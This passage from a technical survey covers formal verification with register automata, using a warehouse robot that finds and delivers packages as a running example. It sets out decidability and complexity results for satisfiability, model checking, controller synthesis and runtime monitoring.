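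Winkler showed in 2025 that it is also decidable whether a controller exists if formulas do not compare values across steps, if they have bounded lookback, or if they only compare rational variables with each other and with constants. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Its monitor for language-model agents, ContrAgent, evaluates each condition from the current event and a stored session state, so the logic it monitors is plain LTLf. Any link between a delivery and an earlier find has to be recorded in the session state.

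### Choosing a fragment

The table also includes Guha and Rishal's extension of two-variable logic, which can express Rules A to D on finite runs. If the loading docks are on a short, fixed list, every fragment in the table can also express Rule F.

| Restriction | Runs | Cost of testing satisfiability | Rules it can express | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety formulas with one register | never-ending | EXPSPACE-complete | B, D | Rule A needs a deadline |
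| Identifiers that return later, without conditions, in a fixed number of fields | finite | PSPACE-complete | A, B | Finds and deliveries need separate fields |
| Identifiers that return later, with conditions | both | 2EXPSPACE-complete | A, B | Earlier events with the same identifier |
| Basic Data LTL | both | as hard as Petri net reachability | A, B, C | Conditions on what happens before the same package returns |
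| One register, forward-looking, with Figueira's quantifiers | finite | decidable, not primitive recursive | A, B, D | Rule C, though not its violations |
| Guha and Rishal's extension | finite | decidable, not primitive recursive | A, B, C, D | Independent reports for different kinds of package |
| At most k packages pending | both | PSPACE-complete | A, C (strict version), D, E, F | Larger backlogs, and Rule B |
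| LTLf modulo theories, with comparisons only | finite | decidable | as in the row above, and due dates | Larger backlogs, and Rule B |
| A fixed list of n packages and their addresses | both | PSPACE-complete | all six | Any conclusion about more than n packages, unless there is a cut-off |

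## Checking a controller against the rules

If the designer already has a controller for the robot, model checking can test whether every run of that controller meets the rules. This can be far easier than testing satisfiability, which is whether any run at all meets them. For Rules B, C and D with separate reports for small and large packages, no general test for satisfiability exists, but a program can check whether a given robot with a fixed number of registers obeys them.

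### A robot that carries one package

Consider a robot that carries one package at a time. Its controller is a one-register automaton that keeps the carried package in its register:

| State | Event | Test | Store the identifier? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | find | none | yes | carrying |
| free | report | none | no | free |
| carrying | find | differs from the register | no | carrying |
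| carrying | deliver | equals the register | no | free |

The robot starts in "free", and its shift can end whenever it is in that state. The third row is there because the scanner stays on while the robot drives. If another package comes into view, the robot logs it but cannot pick it up.

The automaton accepts every record that this robot could produce. Exibard and colleagues define a controller as correct if the rule allows every run the controller can produce.

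To look for a run that breaks Rule A, we combine the controller with the one-register automaton for violations of Rule A. That automaton stays in "watch" until it picks a find, and it accepts if it is in "wait" when the record ends. A record that both automata accept is a run in which the robot breaks Rule A.

The combined automaton has two registers, and the search needs to know only whether they hold the same package. The robot's register matters only while it is carrying something, which leaves five combinations:

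| No. | Robot | Violation automaton | Registers | After a find | After a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | watch | | 2 or 3 | impossible |
| 2 | carrying | watch | | 2 or 4 | 1 |
| 3 | carrying | wait | same package | 3 | path ends, no violation |
| 4 | carrying | wait | different packages | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | free | wait | | 3 or 4 | impossible |

Both automata accept only in combination 5. The shortest way there from combination 1 is through 2 and 4, with the events find, find, deliver. The second find must differ from the package in the robot's register, and the delivery must match it, so the run is

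find p1, find p2, deliver p1

The shift then ends with p2 still on its shelf.

One repair is to switch off the scanner while the robot is carrying something, which removes the third row of the controller. The search then can't reach combinations 4 and 5, so it stops after checking the other three. This proves that the repaired robot meets Rule A in shifts of any length, with any number of packages.

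When runs never end, the search must also check for loops. If the repaired robot may pause while carrying p1, it could pause forever, which breaks Rule A. A designer who considers this unrealistic can add the condition that the robot is free infinitely often.

### One rule at a time

A program can check a controller against each rule separately, because every run meets both Rule A and Rule B exactly when every run meets Rule A and every run meets Rule B. Satisfiability can't be checked one rule at a time, because two rules can each be satisfiable even if no single run meets both.

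Checking a register-automaton controller against a list of rules is decidable if each rule's violations are recognized by a nondeterministic register automaton. These automata are closed under union, so a single one can recognize every run that breaks at least one rule. Combining it with the controller only adds the controller's registers. The emptiness test of Demri and Lazić then decides whether the robot can break any of the rules, on finite or infinite runs.

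Checking a controller against a rule is PSPACE-complete. The general problem is this hard because, when no run can satisfy the rule, the check amounts to testing whether the controller has any runs, which is already PSPACE-hard. If the number of registers is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The violation automata may also guess identifiers. A guessed identifier either equals one in another register or differs from all of them, so the search can try each case. Piórkowski shows that satisfiability is decidable for Scoped MSO, the logic equivalent to these automata, even when identifiers are ordered like the rational numbers. A designer can therefore also describe violations in this logic.

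All six rules qualify. The next table gives the results for the robot with its scanner always on and for the repaired robot, assuming the robot never finds the same package twice. For Rule F, the robot needs another register for the address of the package it is carrying.

| Rule | Registers in the search | Scanner always on | Scanner off while carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | breaks it: find p1, find p2, deliver p1 | meets it |
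| B | 2 | meets it | meets it |
| C | 2 | meets it | meets it |
| D | 2 | breaks it: find p1, find p2, deliver p1, report | meets it |
| E | 3 | meets it | meets it |
| F | 4 | meets it | meets it |

Without the assumption, both robots break Rule B with "find p1, deliver p1, find p1, deliver p1", because they keep no record of what they have delivered.

For these robots, the search can easily include the assumption. For every rule except C, each identifier in a register comes from an earlier find, so a find that matches a register would be a repeat, and the search rules it out. A find that matches no register can always be given a new identifier, because neither automaton still stores the old one. Rule C holds even without the assumption.

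Checking takes more computation when the robot can hold more packages. For a robot that carries up to five, the search for Rule A needs six registers, which have 877 equality patterns, and the search for Rule E needs seven, which have 4,140.

These results are consistent with the undecidability of satisfiability. To run a two-counter program without breaking Rule C or D, a robot may have to keep track of any number of pending packages, which a robot with k registers cannot do. Checking is also easier because the search can follow only the one or two packages in a violation.

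### Rules that ask for at least one event

Some rules have the opposite form. For example, a warehouse might require the robot to scan at least one package twice in every shift, as a spot check on its scanner. *Towards Efficient Matching of Regexes with Backreferences using Register Set Automata* (2022) uses this kind of language as an example. A nondeterministic automaton can recognise the shifts that satisfy the rule. As with Rule B, no nondeterministic automaton can recognise the violations, which are the shifts in which no package is scanned twice, so the method above does not apply.

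Checking a controller against such a rule is an inclusion problem for register automata. If automaton A represents the controller and automaton B the rule, the problem is to decide whether B accepts every data word that A accepts. In *Bidimensional linear recursive sequences and universality of unambiguous register automata*, Barloy and Clemente (2021) call this the central verification question for register automata. Universality, the problem of deciding whether B accepts every data word, is the special case in which the controller can do anything.

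For the spot check, one register is enough and the automaton does not have to guess. Demri and Lazić show that inclusion in such an automaton is decidable on finite runs, but not primitive recursive. The program decides it by counting stored identifiers, as in the satisfiability test for one register. On infinite runs, a program can confirm that a correct controller is correct, but it cannot detect every faulty one.

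The same results hold for rules given by alternating automata with one register, and therefore for forward-looking freeze formulas with one register. This includes rules with an assumption, such as "either the robot finds some package twice, or Rule A holds". The assumption added little to the difficulty of checking in the example above because those robots deliver only packages in their register, but it can add much more in other cases.

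A test engineer can easily run into the undecidable case. Suppose the engineer writes a simulator that produces faulty shifts for testing a monitor, and wants every shift to break at least one of Rules B, C and D. The simulator's rule is then the union of three kinds of violation. A nondeterministic automaton with one register can recognise this union, but it has to guess an identifier for violations of Rule C.

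Suppose the simulator prints the events of a two-counter program in the right order but chooses the packages' identifiers arbitrarily. The counter-machine reduction shows that the simulator can produce a fault-free shift exactly when the program halts. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such simulator, whether all its shifts are faulty.

Czerwiński, Mottet and Quaas (2021), in *New Techniques for Universality in Unambiguous Register Automata*, show that universality for one register with guessing is undecidable for the same reason: the automaton can use a guess to pick out a decrement that has no earlier increment. Without guessing, universality is Ackermann-complete for one register and undecidable for two. Dropping Rule C from the list of faults therefore makes the engineer's problem decidable, though solving it can still take an enormous amount of computation.

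The automaton for violations of Rule C therefore causes no difficulty when it describes what a robot must avoid, but the check can become undecidable when the automaton is part of the description of what a simulator must produce.

A tool can still attempt the undecidable cases. *First Order Alternation* (2018) translates inclusion between register automata into an emptiness problem for another kind of automaton. It gives a procedure for solving the emptiness problem, but the procedure may never halt.

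### Rules with at most one accepting run

Inclusion becomes much easier if the rule's automaton is unambiguous, meaning it has at most one accepting run on each data word. The rule "the last package the robot scans in a shift must be one it has scanned before" has such an automaton. It picks the most recent earlier scan of that package, stores the identifier and checks that it next appears in the last scan. Only one earlier scan fits, so there is at most one accepting run. The spot check has no unambiguous automaton.

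Barloy and Clemente decide universality for these automata by counting. An unambiguous automaton has exactly one accepting run for each data word it accepts. It therefore accepts every data word of length n exactly when it has as many accepting runs of that length as there are data words, counting both up to renaming. If all events have the same label, the number S(n, k) of data words with n events and k different identifiers follows the recurrence

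S(n, k) = S(n−1, k−1) + k · S(n−1, k)

The last event has either a new identifier, which gives the first term, or one of the k that have already occurred. For six events, the values for k = 1 to 6 are 1, 31, 90, 65, 15 and 1, which add up to the 203 groupings mentioned at the beginning. Barloy and Clemente show that the number of accepting runs obeys similar recurrences. Universality then reduces to testing whether a sequence defined by such recurrences is always 0, and the whole procedure takes at most doubly exponential time.

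Czerwiński and colleagues instead follow all runs of the automaton at once. They prove that if an unambiguous automaton accepts every data word, the number of different register contents that can occur with any one state at the same time is below a bound exponential in the number of registers. The search can therefore stop when the runs exceed this bound or none of them is in an accepting state, because either shows that the automaton rejects some data word. This method takes exponential space, or polynomial space for a fixed number of registers. They extend both space bounds from universality to inclusion.

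*Orbit-Finite-Dimensional Vector Spaces and Weighted Register Automata* (2021) gives an algorithm that tests whether two unambiguous automata accept the same data words. It runs in exponential time, or polynomial time if the number of registers is fixed, and works even for automata with guessing and ordered identifiers. If the controller and the rule are both unambiguous, the algorithm can check one against the other, because the controller is correct exactly when it accepts the same data words as the intersection of the controller and the rule.

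| How the designer describes the rule | Checking all finite runs of a register automaton |
|---|---|
| Nondeterministic automaton for the violations, with or without guessing | PSPACE-complete |
| Unambiguous automaton for the rule, without guessing | exponential space at most |
| Nondeterministic automaton for the rule, one register, without guessing | decidable, not primitive recursive |
| Nondeterministic automaton for the rule, one register, with guessing | undecidable |
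| Nondeterministic automaton for the rule, two or more registers | undecidable |

### Asking for one good run

A designer may also want to know whether the controller has at least one run that meets the rules. Demri, Lazić and Sangnier (2008), in *Model checking memoryful linear-time logics over one-counter automata*, describe this form of model checking as a variant of satisfiability in which the run must come from a given system. If the system can produce every possible run, the problem is ordinary satisfiability.

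Some such questions are easy. For example, checking whether the robot ever finds a package only requires searching for a path that includes a find. But the engineer might ask whether the simulator can produce a shift without faults, perhaps to check that the monitor stays silent on it. Such a shift must satisfy Rules B, C and D, which a freeze formula with one register and past operators can express. The simulator can produce one exactly when some shift breaks none of the rules, so this question is also undecidable.

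### Robots that keep a list

Real robot software usually keeps pending packages in a list with no fixed limit, which no register automaton can model. For some rules, though, it is enough to follow one package and count the others.

Suppose a robot finds each package only once, adds it to a list and delivers the packages in any order. To look for a violation of Rule A, the search marks one package when the robot finds it and follows only paths on which that package is never delivered. A counter tracks the other packages on the list, going up by 1 at each find and down by 1 at each delivery. The list is empty only when the counter is 0 and no marked package is waiting. If the search can reach the end of a shift with the marked package still waiting, the robot can break Rule A. If the software ends a shift only when the list is empty, the search finds no such path, however long the list grows.

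The search works on a one-counter automaton. Deciding whether such an automaton can reach a given state is comparatively easy, but Demri and colleagues show that freeze formulas make the problem much harder. In their setting, each event's identifier is the counter's value.

For example, suppose the robot keeps packages in a dead-end lane and can remove only the one it put in last. The number of packages in the lane then identifies a place in it. The formula

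G(find → ↓XF↑)

stores this number just before each find adds a package and requires the number to return later. It can return only when the robot has taken that package out again, so the formula expresses Rule A for the lane.

It is undecidable whether some run of a one-counter automaton satisfies a given freeze formula, even if the formula has one register, only the operators X and F, and no labels. The problem remains undecidable on finite runs, even though satisfiability for the same formulas is decidable there. The difference must come from the counter, which changes by at most 1 at each step. If the formulas could enforce this limit on arbitrary identifiers, their satisfiability would be undecidable too. For a deterministic one-counter automaton, the problem is PSPACE-complete, but such a system has only one run, like a robot that repeats a fixed routine.

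It also helps to restrict the formulas to flat ones, in which ↓ may not appear inside a G or anywhere else that would make the formula store new values repeatedly along a run. *Model Checking Flat Freeze LTL on One-Counter Automata* (Lechner, Mayr and colleagues, 2016) proved that the "some run" problem is decidable for these formulas, and *The Complexity of Flat Freeze LTL* (Bollig, Quaas and Sangnier, 2016) proved that it is NEXPTIME-complete.

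The formula for the lane is not flat, because its ↓ is inside a G, but its negation, F(find ∧ ↓¬XF↑), is flat because it stores a value only once. A program can therefore decide whether every run meets the rule by searching for a run that breaks it. With register automata, too, the violation is easier to handle than the rule.

### Tables with a size limit

Warehouse software often keeps tables of packages, places and customers, not just a list. In *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (2012), Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues study systems whose state is a whole database. Actions update the database and can bring in new values from outside. Checking these systems is undecidable in general, even for a rule of the form G p, where p is a proposition that mentions no identifiers.

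Verification is decidable for state-bounded systems, which never have more than a fixed number of values in the database at once, although infinitely many may pass through it. The algorithm builds a finite version of the system. When an action brings in a new value, the algorithm reuses one that occurred earlier and has since left the database, if there is one. The finite version satisfies the same formulas as the original, provided that the formulas follow an object only while it remains in the database.

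Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that checking state-bounded systems is undecidable if formulas can still refer to objects that have left the current state. A table that holds only the current event is very small, but any sequence of packages can pass through it over time.

Rule B forbids delivering a package twice, so it refers to packages that have left the list. A designer can still check it by adding one cell to the database. The cell may copy any package when it is delivered, and then keeps it. The search then looks for a later delivery of the same package. The system remains state-bounded because the database grows by only one value.

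Rules need careful wording when objects can disappear. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues give formulas about students who should graduate. One requires that each student can remain in the database until graduation, while another is also satisfied if the student leaves the database. If the objects were packages instead of students, a robot could satisfy the weaker formula by deleting a package from its list.

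*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) gives a similar result for the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. One of its examples is a warehouse with k storage places and a shipping dock. An item can arrive only when the dock is empty, a robot moves items between free places, and items leave from the dock. The warehouse holds at most k + 1 items at any time, but any number can pass through. Because an item stays in the warehouse from its arrival until it leaves, the paper's logic can follow it and express a version of Rule A. Checking is EXPTIME-complete.

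They also show how to check whether a system stays within a particular bound, such as 50 packages. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that state-boundedness is undecidable, meaning that no program can decide in general whether some bound exists, so they give a checkable condition that guarantees one. The condition is roughly that no part of the process that keeps generating new values may feed a part that keeps copying them forward.

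De Giacomo and colleagues also point out that one can make any system respect a bound by blocking actions that would exceed it. For instance, a phone with full memory takes no more photos. A robot with a full list would log no more finds, so it could meet Rule A while driving past packages it can see. Blocking can also leave a system stuck, so an action that frees space should always be available.

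### Neural networks and extracted models

If the controller is a neural network, there is usually no table of transitions to check. A designer can extract a register automaton from the network's observed behaviour and check that instead. The result applies to the automaton, and whether it also holds for the network depends on how the two are related.

If the automaton allows everything the network might do, and possibly more, a successful check covers the network too, but a violation may be a false alarm because the network might never behave that way. If the automaton allows only behaviour the network can produce, every violation is real, but a successful check covers only that part of the network's behaviour. An automaton fitted to examples may guarantee neither that violations are real nor that a successful check covers the network. The designer can still replay a violation on the real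 robot to see whether it occurs, but has no comparable test for a successful check.

A register automaton treats all packages alike, but a network that reads the digits of a barcode may respond differently to two codes in otherwise identical situations. Testing a run with one choice of names is enough only if renaming packages never changes what the network does. Replacing each barcode with a randomly chosen name before the network reads it makes dependence on particular codes less likely, but does not prove that the network treats all names alike.

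The one-package robot shows how a successful check can mislead. Suppose a network controls the robot and its scanner is always on, but in all the recorded shifts no second package came into view while the robot was carrying one. The extracted automaton would have no transition for that event, like the repaired controller, and would pass the check for Rule A. The real robot could still log p2 while delivering p1 and leave p2 on the shelf.

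## Building a controller from the rules

The synthesis problem is to compute a controller from the rules, if one exists. It is harder than satisfiability, which requires only that at least one run follows the rules, because the robot does not choose which packages it finds. The controller must produce a run that follows the rules whatever the depot contains.

For example, suppose the robot must announce, just before each find, whether the next package will be small or large. Some runs contain only correct announcements, so the rule is satisfiable. But no controller can guarantee it, because the next package can always be the other size.

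### A game between the depot and the robot

Synthesis treats a run as a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment (here the depot) chooses an input such as "find p1" or "idle", and the controller answers with an output such as "deliver p1", "report" or "idle". The controller wins if the resulting data word meets the rules. A set of rules is realisable if some controller wins against every sequence of inputs.

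Dividing the events in this way makes Rule B unrealisable, because the robot can avoid delivering a package twice but cannot stop the depot from showing it the same package twice. The designer could require the other rules only as long as no package appears twice, but universal automata cannot express that kind of assumption. A simpler repair is to forbid a second delivery only if the robot has not found the package again since the first. A universal automaton with one register can express this version.

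### Register transducers

A register transducer is a controller with finitely many states and registers. At the start, every register holds the same initial identifier, which we can take to be a name that no package has. Each round has four steps:

1. The transducer reads a label and an identifier, and compares the identifier with its registers.
2. It stores the identifier in some of its registers, or in none.
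3. It outputs a label together with the identifier in one of its registers.
4. It moves to its next state.

The state, the label and the result of the comparison determine everything the transducer does, so it produces exactly one output for each input and applies the same rules to every package.

Exibard and colleagues illustrate the definition with their server, which must eventually grant every client's request. With finds as requests and deliveries as grants, this is Rule A. The following transducer realises it with one state and one register:

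| Input | Store the identifier? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| find | yes | deliver, with the identifier in the register |
| idle | no | idle |

The controller delivers each package in the same round it finds it, so it never has to remember more than one. *Bounded Synthesis of Register Transducers* (Khalimov, Maderbacher and Bloem, 2018) uses an earlier definition in which a transducer outputs before it stores, so that version of the controller answers one round late.

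A transducer can output only the initial identifier or one it has read. If it stores only the packages it finds and never delivers the initial identifier, it meets Rule C automatically.

### Adding travel time

A real robot needs time to reach the delivery point, and more packages may come into view on the way. Suppose k + 1 different packages appear before the first delivery. A controller with k registers can hold at most k of their identifiers, so the identifier of at least one package p is in no register. The controller can store an identifier only while reading it, so if p never appears again, the controller can no longer name p and breaks Rule A. Extra states do not help, because finitely many states cannot record which of infinitely many packages is missing.

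Even a short delay has this effect if it applies to every package. *Register-Bounded Synthesis* (Khalimov and Kupferman, 2019) gives the example of a controller that must eventually output each input value twice. In the warehouse, the two outputs could be "pick up p" and "deliver p". If a new package appears at the depot in every round, a robot with k registers has made 2k + 1 outputs after 2k + 1 rounds, enough to finish at most k packages. It cannot store the other k + 1 in its k registers. A robot with five registers has lost track of a package by round 11.

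A controller with an unlimited queue can meet this rule. It adds each new package at the back, outputs the one at the front twice and then removes it. The queue grows forever, but the controller finishes the n-th package by round 2n. But synthesis for controllers with a queue is undecidable. Exibard and colleagues mention a sound but incomplete algorithm. Any controller it returns is correct, but it may fail to find one that exists.

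Another solution is to change the depot. If a conveyor belt stops whenever k packages are pending, k registers are enough. If packages stay on their shelves and the robot passes them repeatedly, the designer can weaken Rule A to "the robot later delivers every package it finds while it is free". One register is enough for this rule, since the robot can ignore everything it sees while carrying a package. The robot also meets the original Rule A if every package it ignores comes into view again while the robot is free.

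### When a program can find a controller

Exibard and colleagues determined when synthesis is decidable for rules given as register automata. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME are the classes of problems that a program can solve in exponential and doubly exponential time, respectively.

| Automaton for the rules | Any number of controller registers | At most k controller registers |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with restricted outputs | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME, or EXPTIME if k is at least the automaton's number of registers |
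| Nondeterministic | undecidable | undecidable, even for k = 1 |
| Universal | undecidable | 2EXPTIME |
| Nondeterministic, without tests on inputs | left open | 2EXPTIME |

In the first row, every output must carry an identifier that is in one of the automaton's registers. A controller that keeps a copy of these registers therefore always has the identifiers it needs. If any controller realises the rules, then so does one with as many registers as the automaton. A program can find it by solving a game whose positions combine the automaton's states with the equality patterns of its registers.

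A deterministic automaton with five registers can express Rule A for up to five pending packages. For synthesis, it should accept every run in which the depot exceeds this limit, because the robot cannot prevent that.

The last row covers rules about how outputs copy earlier inputs. In one example from the paper, the controller must copy every input except one and replace that one with an identifier it read earlier.

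### Why a bound helps universal automata but not nondeterministic ones

For nondeterministic automata, the proof relies on the problem of deciding whether an automaton N accepts every finite data word, which is undecidable for two registers. Exibard and colleagues turn N into a rule for a controller. The environment sends a data word w, then a signal, then further events. The controller has two permitted ways to answer:

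- It may copy every input, but only if N accepts w.
- It may copy every input but swap the labels of the first two events after the signal.

The controller cannot swap the labels, because it would have to output the second label before reading it. It must therefore copy them, so a controller exists exactly when N accepts every w. Copying needs only one register, so limiting the number of registers does not make the problem decidable.

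For universal automata, Khalimov and colleagues had left the case without a bound open. Exibard and colleagues proved it undecidable by using the memory problem from the previous example. Let U be a universal automaton. The depot shows some packages, which the controller copies, and then sends a signal. From then on, the controller must do one of two things:

- name every package shown before the signal again and again forever, or
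- output a data word that U accepts, followed by one fixed event forever.

If U accepts nothing, only the first option remains, and the depot can defeat any controller by showing more packages than the controller has registers. If U accepts some data word w with n different identifiers, a controller with n + 2 registers can store the first n packages. If the depot shows no others, the controller names these n in rotation. Otherwise it outputs w with the n stored packages in place of the original identifiers, using the pattern of w built into its states. U still accepts, because renaming identifiers does not change whether a register automaton accepts a word.

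A controller therefore exists exactly when U accepts some word, which no program can decide in general. The number of registers the controller needs depends on how many identifiers w contains, and no program can compute an upper limit on that number either. This difficulty does not arise when k is fixed, because the depot can stop showing new packages after the signal, leaving the controller with a bounded number of names to use.

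### Turning the problem into a finite game

Khalimov and colleagues were the first to prove that synthesis from universal automata is decidable when the controller has at most k registers. They reduced the problem to ordinary synthesis, where both players choose from finite lists of letters. Exibard and colleagues later gave a shorter proof.

1. **Replace identifiers with actions.** An input letter consists of a label and the set of registers that hold the current identifier. An output letter consists of a label, the registers in which to store the identifier, and the register to output. With five registers, there are 32 input letters for each input label and 160 output letters for each output label.
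2. **Define the good sequences.** One sequence of actions matches many data words, because "differs from every register" fits any identifier the controller does not hold. A sequence is good if *every* data word that matches it meets the rules.
3. **Recognise the bad sequences.** Reading the universal automaton as a nondeterministic one gives an automaton for violations. A program runs it alongside the controller's k registers and keeps only the equality pattern of all the registers, as in the emptiness test. The result is a finite automaton that accepts a sequence of actions if some matching data word breaks the rules.
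4. **Take the complement.** Standard constructions turn this automaton into a deterministic one for the good sequences.
5. **Solve the game.** The two players move along the states of the deterministic automaton. If the controller can win, it can do so with a finite-state strategy that reads comparisons and outputs storage instructions. That strategy is a register transducer.

The environment might choose contradictory comparisons, for example that an identifier equals register 1 but not register 2 when both registers hold the same package. No data word matches such a sequence of comparisons, so the sequence counts as good and the environment gains nothing by playing it.

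For the rule that requires "pick up p" and then "deliver p" for every package, the program reports that no controller with one register exists. In the first round, the depot plays "find, differs", and the controller stores the package and picks it up. In the second round, the depot plays "find, differs" again, and the controller loses either the first package, by storing the new one over it before delivering it, or the second, by not storing it. The depot then repeats "find, differs" forever. In one of the matching data words, every find is a new package, so the lost one never returns. This data word breaks the rule, which makes the sequence bad.

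That answer does not rule out a controller with two registers. A designer could try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the search would never end for this rule.

### Why a short list of packages is not enough

Khalimov and colleagues explain that seven identifiers are enough to check a finished controller with five registers against a one-register rule. This does not by itself mean that one can build a controller by running ordinary synthesis with seven named packages.

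But ordinary synthesis could return a controller whose states record which of the seven packages are pending, with up to 128 possible sets. That controller would have no transition for an eighth package. The program would have to restrict its search to controllers whose moves depend only on comparisons with registers, and Khalimov and colleagues found that standard methods for synthesis with partial information do not directly allow this restriction. The reduction avoids the problem because its letters contain no names.

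### What the search costs

The automaton in Khalimov and colleagues' construction has one state for each combination of a state of the rule's automaton and an equality pattern of all the registers. In their requests-and-grants example, the rule's automaton has two states and one register. Adding a five-register controller gives six registers, which have 203 equality patterns, so the constructed automaton has 406 states. With a ten-register controller, it has 1,357,140. The running time can be exponential in the number of states.

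In Khalimov and Kupferman's analysis, the time to build a controller is exponential in the number of controller registers but doubly exponential in the number of registers in the rule's automaton. The controller's registers add less time because a controller has only one run, whereas a universal automaton can have many runs whose registers hold different packages. Writing rules with few registers is therefore worthwhile, even if the robot needs many.

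The environment can also be limited to a fixed number of registers. For some rules, no controller within its limit can guarantee success, and no environment within its limit can guarantee a violation. A failed search for a controller therefore does not always mean that there is one such environment that defeats every controller.

### Starting from a formula

Khalimov and colleagues also accept rules written in a temporal logic with quantifiers over identifiers. Rule A becomes "for every identifier d, G(find d → F deliver d)", where d keeps the same value throughout the run. To find violations, their program translates the negation of the rule into an automaton that guesses d at the start. The program then tries to remove the guess by storing d when it first appears in the input.

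This works for Rule A, because a violation begins with a find, but not for Rule C, because no nondeterministic automaton can recognise its violations without guessing. That limitation matters little, because a transducer can meet Rule C by construction.

Dauvier, Filiot and Reynier, in *Register-Bounded Synthesis from Constraint LTL*, start from a different logic, which compares values a fixed number of steps apart. If *found* and *delivered* are the packages read and output in each round, the formula

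G(found = delivered⁽²⁾)

requires the robot to deliver each package exactly two rounds after finding it. A conveyor belt could do this with three registers, one for the new package and two for those already on the belt. The logic can express Rule A with a deadline, but not Rule A itself.

Synthesis from this logic is 2EXPTIME-complete when the number of registers in the controller is limited. The transducers read several values at once, so an event can carry both a package and its address. The complexity stays the same if the rules refer to inputs that the controller cannot see, such as the contents of a sealed box.

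### Identifiers with an order

Some warehouses number packages by priority. Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov (2022), in *A Generic Solution to Register-bounded Synthesis with an Application to Discrete Orders*, show that synthesis from universal automata remains decidable when identifiers are natural numbers and the automata can test which of two is larger, if the controller has a limited number of registers. Synthesis again takes time doubly exponential in the number of registers. If the number of registers in the rule and the controller is fixed, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

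The order makes the third step of the reduction harder. If the rules can only test equality, a program can find contradictory comparisons by tracking which values are equal. If the rules can also test the order of natural numbers, there may be numbers that satisfy every finite part of a sequence of comparisons but none that satisfy the whole sequence. For example, natural numbers can decrease for any finite number of steps, but not forever. No finite automaton recognises exactly the infinite sequences of comparisons that natural numbers can satisfy.

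The solution is a finite automaton that accepts every possible sequence and some impossible ones, but is exact on sequences that end by repeating a loop forever. This is accurate enough for synthesis because a finite-state controller that fails on any accepted sequence also fails on an accepted sequence that ends in such a loop, which must be a possible one.

An order can also reduce the memory a controller needs. In the paper's example, every number that the controller reads must appear twice in a row in the output, unless some larger number does. Two registers are enough, one for the largest number so far and one for the number the controller is currently repeating. With only one register, a controller that always stores the newest number never outputs any number twice if the environment keeps sending larger ones. If it instead keeps an old number when a larger one arrives, the environment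 can send only smaller numbers from then on, and the controller can never output that larger number.

Dauvier and colleagues report that without the limit on registers, synthesis over the natural numbers with their order is undecidable even for deterministic register automata.

Another obstacle is that some inputs have no correct answer, such as a second find under Rule B. One could require the controller to succeed only on inputs that have a correct answer. This version of synthesis is decidable over a finite alphabet, but Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov note that with register automata it is undecidable even if the controller's registers are limited. Designers therefore have to write their assumptions about the depot into the rules.

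### Tools for infinite-state synthesis

Several recent tools build controllers for systems with numerical variables. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) presents Prasanva, which looks for one program that works for every value of given integer parameters. In the paper's example, a robot moves along a track between a loading zone at position *min* and an unloading zone at *max*. The robot must visit both zones infinitely often, even though wind can push it one step in either direction.

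Prasanva builds controllers for a few small tracks and compares them to guess a general program. It then tries to prove the program correct for all tracks. If the proof fails, it finds a track length for which the program fails, adds a controller for that length and tries again. The loop may never end, because the problem is undecidable even in cases where synthesis for each individual track is decidable.

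Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2023) handle goals written in full LTL. Their method replaces the numerical system with a finite one, attempts synthesis on it, and refines it whenever the environment wins only because the finite system lacks a detail. *Issy* (2025) describes another tool for infinite-state synthesis, along with a public collection of benchmarks. It compares this tool with another, sweap, on benchmarks from Azzopardi and colleagues.

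The parameters in Prasanva are numbers, not sets of packages, and a specification has a fixed list of variables. If the depot never has more than k packages pending, a designer could still use k integer variables as registers and require each to be empty infinitely often. If the packages are interchangeable, a single variable can count the backlog, however large it grows.

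## Monitoring a run as it happens

A monitor is a program that reads the robot's events one at a time and checks them against the rules. It works with any controller, including a neural network that nobody can model-check, but it checks only the runs that take place.

A monitor can easily check a finished run against a rule, even one whose satisfiability is undecidable, because it considers a single run with finitely many identifiers rather than infinitely many possible runs. In a run of n events, each of a freeze formula's k registers is either empty or holds one of at most n identifiers. Starting with the smallest subformulas, a program can tabulate whether each subformula holds at each event for each possible combination of register contents. The table has at most n(n + 1)ᵏ entries per subformula, which is about a million for one register and 1,000 events. Past operators add no difficulty,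 because the whole record is available.

### The set of pending packages

Rule A needs no such table. The monitor keeps a set of identifiers, which is empty at the start:

- On "find p", it adds p to the set.
- On "deliver p", it removes p if p is in the set.
- When the run ends, Rule A holds exactly if the set is empty.

On the six-event example, this gives:

| Event | Set afterwards | Rule A if the run ended here |
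|---|---|---|
| find p1 | p1 | broken |
| find p2 | p1, p2 | broken |
| deliver p2 | p1 | broken |
| find p3 | p1, p3 | broken |
| deliver p1 | p3 | broken |
| deliver p3 | empty | met |

With a hash table, each update takes roughly the same short time however many packages are pending.

The memory grows with the backlog, and no exact monitor can avoid this. Any subset of n packages could be pending, so the monitor must distinguish 2ⁿ sets, as a finite automaton for Rule A must. This takes at least n bits, because b bits can hold only 2ᵇ different values. If the packages are known in advance, one bit for each is enough.

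Without a list of packages in advance, the monitor needs more memory for each pending one. Twelve-digit barcodes allow about 2⁷³⁶ different sets of 20 packages, so the monitor needs at least 736 bits to tell them apart. Storing the 20 codes directly takes 800 bits, which is close to the minimum. Even a million pending packages fit in 5 megabytes, so memory is rarely a practical problem in a warehouse, although no fixed amount is enough for every run.

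If other software guarantees Rules B and C, a single counter of finds minus deliveries can replace the set. For up to 20 packages, the counter needs five bits.

The other rules need similar bookkeeping. For Rule E, the table assumes that Rules B and C hold.

| Rule | What the monitor stores | When a breach shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pending packages | At the end of the run |
| B | Every package found and every package delivered | At the second find or delivery |
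| C | Every package found | At the delivery |
| D | Pending packages | At the report |
| E | Each pending package's place in the order of finds, and the latest place delivered so far | At the delivery that is out of order |
| F | The address of every package found | At the delivery |

The records for Rules B, C and F never shrink. If a robot handles a million packages but never has more than five pending, its monitor for Rule A stores at most five identifiers at a time, while its monitor for Rule B ends up storing a million.

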